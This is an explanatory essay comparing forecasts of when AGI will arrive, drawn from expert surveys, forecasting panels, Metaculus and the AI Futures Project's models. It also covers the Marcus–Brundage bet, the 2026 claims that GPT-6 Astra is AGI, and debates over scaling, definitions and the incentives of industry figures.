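An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Yet the forecast for occupations is more than half a century later, so the date in a news story depends heavily on which question it reports. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest round, the researchers who ran that round don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording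 may contribute. The occupations question follows questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may remind people of obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not.

AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. It emailed 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses (about 10%), and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The date of 2042 therefore reflects opinions given before any of the results from 2025 and 2026.

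The low response rate is a problem too. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, posted the previous results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), and a commenter objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the invitation. The team had found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but this can't rule out that those who answered held different opinions from those who didn't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Both effects would make the dates too early. The surveys probably also under-represent staff at the leading companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on, and this would make the dates too late.

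The absence of company researchers matters because they seem to hold different views. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies building the most advanced models.

A newer survey gives much earlier dates, but it is small. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. In total,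 66% thought it was already here or expected it within five years. However, 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. The definition does not require the system to be cheap or to do physical work, so these answers do not show that researchers have moved their forecasts from 2042 to about 2030.

### A standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly, which makes it easier to see whether they are changing their minds. Its panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and *superforecasters*, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers they gave between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

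It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of that job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. This is a much higher standard than Legg's minimal AGI.

Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then gave the year they expected this, assuming it happens. The median expert put the probability at 80% and the year at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also put the probability at 80%, with a median year of 2047.

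News stories often overstate this as "experts expect AGI by 2050". The 2050 date applies only if the event happens this century, so the conditional chances must be multiplied by 0.8 to get the overall chances.

| Year | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance is therefore about 40% by 2050. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is around 2057 by linear interpolation between the two nearest figures.

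These are approximations, because the panel's medians come from different people. Suppose a panel has three members:

| Panellist | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050 if it happens | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| B | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |
| C | 30% | 95% | 28.5% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 28.5% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, but the median of the panellists' actual forecasts is 28.5%. Most of the difference comes from C, who thinks AGI will come soon or probably not this century. An exact figure would require multiplying each person's two answers before taking the median. The error could also be large in the real panel, because its experts disagree widely. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half the variation in their forecasts, and each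 expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

The event being forecast is also a vote, and a majority might recognise AGI only some years after it arrived. In an earlier question about votes, panellists predicted what share of the panel would choose each of three descriptions of AI progress by 2030, and the institute at first mistakenly reported those shares as probabilities. The two differ: someone could be 90% sure that the fastest description will win and still expect only 60% of the panel to choose it. After readers pointed out the error, the institute revised its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

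### Metaculus

On the forecasting site Metaculus, anyone can answer a question and update their answer as news arrives, and the site combines the forecasts. On 26 July 2026, the site listed a combined forecast of 23 August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI system, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the first "general AI system", from about 1,900.

The weaker question requires one system to pass a fairly easy form of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, and to score 90% on a test of common-sense language understanding. The same system must also reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

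The stricter question requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, do well on a broad exam of academic knowledge, and solve interview-level programming problems. It must also control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from instructions. A system could therefore match people at every kind of desk work and still not qualify, so the four years between the two dates partly reflect expected progress in robotics.

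Written criteria make it possible to settle who was right, but they also lead forecasters to focus on the criteria. For example, someone may choose a later date because nobody seems likely to run the required Turing test soon, even if a system could already pass it. Participants choose which questions to answer, so they are not a representative sample of experts or the public.

### The AI Futures Project's model

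The AI Futures Project is a small group known for its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. Its forecasts come from a mathematical model. The first milestone in most of them is the Automated Coder, an AI system so good at programming that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. The update had added newly tested models and METR's revised tasks. Kokotajlo also shortened his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three working years to one.

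By a rough calculation, the changes to those two estimates bring a plain extrapolation forward by two years. The best 80% horizon that April was about 1.5 hours. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes 10.4 doublings, which at four months each would end in October 2029. With the old estimates, it would take 12 doublings of 5.5 months each, ending in October 2031. The published medians are earlier than both dates because the full model also lets AI speed up research and lets horizons grow faster than exponentially.

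The group was unhappy with relying on horizons, since nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other methods. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. The wait is then

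months = D × log₂( (U_AC − 1) / (U_now − 1) )

Here U_now is today's uplift, U_AC is the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives, and D is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's medians of 2, 20 and 5 give log₂(19/1) = 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also mentions other values, which change the date as follows.

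| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | April 2030 |

Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 adds less than four months, so uncertainty about the exact figure hardly matters. Today's uplift matters far more, and it is poorly measured. The value of 4 is the average from a survey of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. The value of 1.04 is the low end of the range from a METR study. METR thinks it is too low because programmers who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part.

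Kokotajlo chose the inputs to all three methods, so their agreement on nearly the same date is weaker confirmation than it sounds. He found it striking that they agreed "independently". The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They also adjust the output by hand. Brendan Halstead, for example, cut the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, to allow for things the model leaves out.

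Since August the group has assumed in its forecasts that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. A government restriction, or more pauses like those at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, would make the real date later, and the forecasts do not include an estimate of how likely that is.

The newest and most dramatic forecasts, from 10 November, are in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They infer that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, consistent with 2^0.8 = 1.74, and say this puts reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. If nobody deliberately slows down, they all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, which is roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the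 best human ones. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance before 2029.

Much of the change depends on the size of the acceleration, which is uncertain. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, which by the same calculation would put AI's contribution between 1.2 and 2.4. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had reported no sustained doubling of its pace. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent. They warn that the modelling may contain errors but doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion.

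In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report, because most of the evidence had been available for months.

### Dates from individuals

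Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has revised his forecast several times in less than a year. Tom's Guide traces the changes:

- In December 2025, he said AGI could be five to ten years away, or about 2030 to 2035.
- In May 2026, he suggested around 2030, possibly sooner.
- In October 2026, he said two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029.

Over those ten months, the late end of his range moved about six years closer. Had he kept the same expected year, the wait would have shortened by only ten months. He told the *Wall Street Journal*'s magazine, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." He has acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take the subject seriously, so his public dates may not match his private ones exactly.

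In September, Hassabis, Legg and James Manyika of Google launched the DeepMind Institute with an essay that defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Legg considered it premature to say AGI had arrived. In November, Legg put the chance of *minimal* AGI before 2028 at 65%. His forecast may be compatible with Hassabis's apparently later date, because a system at the median person's level on most tasks could exist for years before one with all the brain's abilities.

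Many sceptics decline to give a date, but Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He meant a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. He has said he excludes physical work, so robotics does not explain why his date is later than Hassabis's.

### The forecasts side by side

| Forecaster | When | Event | Result |
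|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | Every occupation fully automatable | 50% by 2116 |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | December 2024 | Every occupation fully automatable | 50% by 2098 |
| Cybernews, in Playtech | October 2026 | Matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | 22% say it exists, another 44% within five years |
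| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" system passes four tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | General system, including robotics | October 2032 |
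| Kokotajlo, in Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo, in Lifland and colleagues | August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, no slowdown | 50% before 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, no slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| Zvi | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Somewhat below 50% |
| Hassabis, in Tom's Guide | October 2026 | AGI (all the brain's cognitive capabilities) | 2028 or 2029 |
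| Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | Any economically valuable task, physical work aside | About a decade |

The earliest dates are mostly for the narrowest events. An AI system could replace a laboratory's researchers without being able to do every office job, let alone every occupation, so a forecaster could consistently expect the researchers to be replaceable in 2027 and all office jobs in 2050. But differences in definition don't explain all the disagreement between forecasts. Anyone who expects automated research in 2027 and rapid acceleration afterwards will find it hard to accept a median of 2050 for non-physical work.

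A single date also hides how unsure the forecaster is. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's 10% and 90% dates for superintelligence were 2027 and 2195.

### How earlier forecasts have turned out

Nobody can yet check the accuracy of AGI forecasts, but forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI systems would master particular tests. In a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%, according to the institute's posts. AI reached that level in July 2025.

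The current panel made a similar mistake with LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

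Forecasts of time horizons also began to look too low within weeks. In the spring of 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest 80% horizon at the end of the year would be 3.4 hours. METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 8 May while the survey was still open, was 3.1 hours. The median expert also expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected one by 2028. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months after the Mythos result, it would reach eight hours in early 2027.

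In a more recent case, from mathematics, Murphy and colleagues reported in November 2025 that the median expert saw a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. That would be about 6% a year if the chance were the same every year. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems, came a year later. This suggests that the experts expected a longer wait, although one early success does not make a 60% forecast wrong.

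The AI Futures Project has had to correct its forecasts in both directions. *AI 2027* was less confident about that year than it looked. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, explained at the time that 2027 was only Kokotajlo's single most likely year. His median was already 2028, and other authors' medians ran into the early 2030s. In December 2025, the group's *AI Futures Model* put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. About three months later, the group began moving its dates earlier again. When it graded *AI 2027* in August 2026, it found that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed.

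The scenario's predictions were least accurate about how society would respond. Its authors say their biggest error was in predicting public attention to AI, because the survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase. The scenario also predicted that China would combine its AI companies' work into one national effort by mid-2026, but as far as its authors know, this has not happened.

Experts' repeated underestimates are a good reason to expect AI to beat the next benchmark sooner than a panel predicts, but a weaker reason to move the forecast date for AGI earlier by the same amount. Almost all of these surprises were on tasks with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning works best. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI is broader, requiring a system to outperform strong professionals in every non-physical occupation, including those where nobody can score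 the work automatically.

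## Why experts disagree about how near it is

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that AGI had arrived. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales replied, in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), that he was very confident Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do.

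Neither Brockman nor Huang said what would count as AGI. Huang had accepted a standard in March, when a podcast host asked him whether it would be enough for an AI system to launch, grow and run a billion-dollar company. He answered that AGI was already here. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that Huang's September post did not mention this standard. Nobody has shown Astra building such a company.

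### What Astra's results cover

The AGI Society compared Astra with the tests of general intelligence proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game. Astra does best on unfamiliar puzzle games and hard mathematics, and less well on tests that resemble office work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports scores of 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow. These scores do not show that Astra outperforms people at most valuable work, the standard in OpenAI's charter, and a proper comparison would need people's scores on the same tasks.

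Astra has no results of its own on some of the older tests. The AGI Society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers cannot explain from its design.

The AGI Society also points out that a more capable internal model, not Astra, found the Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI announced within days of these claims. Astra helped to formalise and check it. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but Huang's claim was about Astra.

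### The ten Marcus–Brundage tasks

The most specific of the proposed tests comes from a bet made in December 2024 between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks, and both men agree that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. The terms allow some tailoring to each task, within a budget of roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, but ten completely separate systems would not qualify.

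| Task | Closest evidence | Whose result |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes | 4 points out of 10 for visual processing | GPT-5, an older model |
| Answer questions about a new novel, beyond its literal text | 10 out of 10 for reading and writing | GPT-5 |
| Write biographies and obituaries of newspaper quality without inventing facts | False answers to over 30% of obscure factual questions | GPT-5 |
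| Learn almost any new video game within hours | 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | Astra |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Praise from a legal AI company, but no score | Astra |
| Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work | Astra |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Not among the fields the AGI Society lists for Astra | None |
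| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Not among those fields | None |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | Proofs about Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis | Another OpenAI model; Claude, with a mathematician's guidance |
| Turn proofs in ordinary language into checkable code | A Navier–Stokes proof in code that does not match the written one | Astra |

Astra comes closest on video games, but ARC-AGI-3 covers only small puzzles with fixed rules. The Navier–Stokes code is weak evidence for the last task because it proves the same theorem by another route instead of translating the proof. Marcus and Brundage would require success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

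On the day of Astra's release, Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten. By 6 September he thought Astra might meet one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*.

The list is a demanding standard. Marcus and Brundage expect ordinary adults to manage four of the tasks and experts another two, while the last four are at the limit of human ability. Passing eight therefore requires at least two from that last group, which hardly anyone could do. Forrester objects in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The objection is fair if AGI means Legg's minimal AGI, which only has to match the median person on most tasks. By that standard, failing to follow a film should count against a system far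 more than failing to win an Oscar.

### Will present methods be enough?

Some researchers and companies expect to reach AGI by extending what already works, with larger models, more reinforcement learning and better harnesses. Their best argument is that weaknesses that looked fundamental have repeatedly disappeared. For example, the leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, and Astra came close to a perfect score six months later. Agüera y Arcas offers a theoretical reason to expect this to continue. He considers language an "AGI-complete" task, Musser reports, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. He argues that language models do not separate language from reasoning, unlike people, who can lose their speech to brain damage and still play chess.

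The main difficulty is that the gains have been largest where a program can check the answer. Marcus expected Astra to do best in such areas and to have many problems with open-ended work. If he is right, more training of the same kind will improve the abilities that are already strong but may do little for the rest.

Anthropic has made an unusually bold prediction on this side, expecting what it calls "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes this as a system more skilled than the most capable people, able to work alone for weeks, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. That date is only months away, and by Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August, so progress would have to be extremely fast for the prediction to come true.

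### The AAAI survey and "current approaches"

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey in which 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. About two-thirds of the 475 respondents were academics, so the results reflect opinion in universities more than in the companies building the largest models.

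It isn't clear whether today's systems count as "current approaches". They still learn from predicting text, and most are probably still transformers. But since the survey, developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning on checkable problems and built harnesses that preserve a model's reasoning over long tasks. Someone who counts these changes as refinements could take the results of 2026 as evidence against the 76%, while someone who counts them as new approaches could say the 76% were right and scaling alone would never be enough. Companies disclose too little to settle the matter, and Marcus complains that outsiders don't know much about how Astra works.

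A researcher may think that scaling will fail and still expect another approach to succeed soon, so the 76% figure is also not a forecast of when AGI will come. In the Cybernews survey, if the same people answered both questions, at least 18% (66 + 52.4 − 100) thought that AGI was already here or would arrive within five years, and also that it needed a fundamental breakthrough.

### One or two missing advances

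Experts who think a few more advances are needed can usually name them. IEEE's overview *Artificial general intelligence* lists persistent memory, causal reasoning and continual learning as the abilities that people most often say scaling alone does not address. The case for needing more than scale is strongest for continual learning, because making a model larger does not let its weights change after training.

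It is hard to tell in advance whether fixing a weakness needs a new idea or only better engineering. Astra needed only a better harness to get almost full marks on ARC-AGI-3, which had looked like a test of some missing ability to learn. Better notes and longer contexts might likewise be enough for learning on the job. The list of missing advances could also grow, because fixing one weakness may reveal another. If learning on the job does need a new advance, agents should stop improving after some weeks in the same job, however capable the model is, until somebody makes that advance. Progress could then be fast, since the other parts would already be in place.

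### Are language models the wrong basis?

Marcus believes neural networks must be combined with explicit symbols and rules, like those in older AI programs, to become reliable. He found the compact notation in Astra's ARC-AGI-3 notes "extraordinarily vindicating", and it does support his view that explicit symbols help. But Astra came up with the notation on its own, which weakens the case for starting from a different design. Marcus says the key question is how robust the ability is, and small games cannot show that.

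The linguist Emily Bender and her co-author Alexander Koller made a deeper objection in a 2020 paper, arguing that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They asked readers to imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages without seeing what they refer to. It might pass for one of the islanders in small talk. But when the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks what to do with some sticks, the octopus has no useful answer, because it has never connected the words to sticks or bears.

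They illustrated this with GPT-2, a 2019 model that produced nonsense about the bear and could not complete "three plus five equals". Later models handle both tasks easily. The argument also applies less directly to them, because developers now train models on images and reward them for results such as working code. Bender's objection could still hold if meaning requires more than useful behaviour. But then no test of what a system can do would settle it, and it would not help predict which jobs AI can take over. LeCun's related argument, that systems learn too little about the physical world from text, leads to predictions that researchers can test with robots.

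The sceptical essay *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that by the end of 2027, AI will still be unable to tell original jokes, write clever prose or generate great business ideas, and people will broadly accept that language models have reached a plateau.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raise a different doubt in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They accept that AI may matter as much as electricity did, but expect its effects to take decades, because a new method first has to become a useful product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until their owners rebuilt the layout around electricity, which took about 40 years. Adoption is slower still in medicine and other areas where mistakes are dangerous, often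 for good reason.

The gap between finished tasks and finished products fits this view. Demirer and colleagues found that AI raised coding activity far more than software releases. Roytburg also reports that Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, asked GPT-5.6 to move his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify. It did the job, but Halperin had to supervise it for three hours.

The comparison with electricity is flawed because a motor could not redesign the factory, while an AI system as capable as a good employee could help with its own adoption. It could learn a company's existing software, so the company would not have to replace that software first. AI laboratories can also adopt AI without waiting for hospitals or banks, so research could accelerate while most of the economy changed slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is therefore better supported as a forecast of AI's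 economic effects than as a claim about the limits of its abilities.

Halperin looks for the expected effects in real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders should demand higher rates. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about one point to real rates, so expected growth of 10% a year would mean real rates near 10%. Real rates have risen three or four points since 2021, and he attributes part of that to spending on data centres. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi of MIT found that long-term US government bond yields fell on average by more than a tenth of a point around major model releases, which Halperin reads as a sign of disappointment.

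Interest rates are evidence of what investors expect, and investors can be wrong. Low rates also don't distinguish Narayanan and Kapoor's view from the view that AGI is far away, because both predict them. Even an investor who was sure of rapid growth might not bet on it, because the bet would lose money until other investors agreed.

### Is "general" the wrong target?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, argue for dropping the idea of AGI. They say that people are specialists who seem general only because they can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but an ordinary computer program plays far better, so by any objective standard people are bad at chess. They propose aiming instead for a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important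 that people do, and also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns something new.

Part of their case rests on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method is best for every possible problem. They add that a system with a fixed amount of energy will do better by spending it on a few tasks than by spreading it over infinitely many.

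Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

They are right that "human-level" is an arbitrary standard, but the theorem doesn't prove enough to support their argument. It averages over all possible problems, most of which have no pattern to learn. The problems people care about share much of their structure, so learning one can help with another. That may be why a single model, Astra, is at or near the top in mathematics, computer use and unfamiliar games, although their argument implies that three specialists should win. Chess still supports their argument.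 Their own goal is also hard to measure, because someone has to decide which tasks are important.

If they are right, there is no good answer to when AGI will arrive, and it would be more useful to ask how fast systems learn each new kind of work. Their proposal is close to Chollet's definition, but without human ability as the upper limit.

### Words, facts and evidence

Some of the disagreement is only about what "AGI" means. Agüera y Arcas holds that AGI had arrived by 2023. In April 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen said that OpenAI's o3 was AGI, according to *On Jagged AGI*. In late 2025 Altman said that AGI "kinda went whooshing by", according to *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost*, an NDTV opinion piece. Huang's two announcements followed in 2026. These people are describing different events. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus defines AGI as flexible, general intelligence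 with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a person's. He points out that separate systems could replace every job one at a time without any of them being general, which would transform the economy without producing AGI as he defines it.

Marcus and Brundage, on the other hand, disagree about facts. They accepted the same ten tasks and judges but expected different results. At the odds he took, Brundage needed a 91% (20/22) chance of winning to break even on average. In January 2025 the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. The most important facts in dispute, which experiments could settle, are whether skill at checkable problems carries over to work that nobody can score, and whether an agent can keep improving in one job for months.

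People also disagree about how much weight to give benchmark results compared with everyday experience. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher tried AI on tasks from his own work. One was to move an article from Google Docs to two websites, and the agent handled the footnotes badly. He gave AI a 10% chance of managing the whole task by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by mid-2028. Another task was to write a post, with two rounds of comments from colleagues. The result had so many faults that he would rather have started again, and he gave AI a 50% chance of managing this task by late 2028 or early 2029. He used ChatGPT Atlas, a tool older than Astra, so his results may already be out of date. Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it only does things he could do himself, but faster.

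Reports that an AI system failed at a task and that it scored almost perfectly on a hard test can both be accurate. Benchmark scores usually improve before performance at ordinary work does, because benchmark tasks are well defined and developers can train for them. Optimists expect performance at ordinary work to catch up within a year or two, while sceptics think that for much of that work it may never do so without a change of method. It would be more useful to measure the delay between passing a test and doing the matching job reliably than to measure either result alone.

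### How both sides' predictions turned out

*2025 in AI predictions* collects forecasts that came due that year. The table adds others whose results are now at least partly clear.

| Prediction | Made | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Musk: AI will probably be smarter than any single person in 2025 | 2024 | Mostly false |
| Aidan McLau: 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model solves a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025 | Before 2025 | False; the announced proofs came in September and November 2026 |
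| Marcus: no single system will do more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025 | 2025 | True, by his own later count |
| Marcus: the promise of endless scaling is petering out | October 2025 | Time horizons rose from about 3.6 hours for GPT-5 to at least 16 for Claude Mythos Preview |
| *My AI Predictions for 2027*: AI will beat a wide variety of unfamiliar video games by the end of 2027 | 2025 | True of small puzzle games by September 2026 |

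The optimists' dates were too early, though McLau's was off by less than a year. The sceptics predicted well when they named something difficult that AI would not do by a certain date, but badly when they said that progress was slowing. Marcus made his remark about scaling in a public discussion after the disappointing launch of GPT-5 (Zuckerman 2025, *Govern or be governed*). *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress*, a reply to another of Marcus's articles, argued that GPT-5 was still on trend because it was a very large step beyond GPT-4, though only a small one beyond o3, and later results support that view.

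Marcus does have a defence. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, February 2025), he said that *pure* scaling had failed to produce AGI. Many of the later gains came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning as well as from size. His claim is hard to refute because it is ambiguous about what counts as scaling, as the AAAI survey is. His bets are much better evidence of what he expects, because they have deadlines and judges.

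### Who benefits

In his post, Huang credited Astra to more than 100,000 chips sold by his company, Nvidia, and promised 400,000 more. Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion, and Marcus publicly asked whether Huang had a financial reason to declare AGI. OpenAI raised money in March at a valuation of $852 billion, and NDTV argues in its piece that the prospect of AGI keeps investors from valuing such companies as ordinary software firms. The definition of AGI can also affect contracts. Marcus cites a report that Microsoft and OpenAI considered defining it as $100 billion in profits, and he says the iPhone met that standard long ago.

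The people who speak for these companies disagree. Altman recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, as The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports. A slowdown would cost OpenAI money, which makes the call more credible, but warning that a product is powerful can also advertise it.

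Critics have interests too. LeCun runs a company that builds an alternative to language models, and Marcus has written several books about AI and built his reputation partly by challenging it. Marcus's statement that Astra seems to be a genuine advance therefore deserves more weight than the same statement from Brockman.
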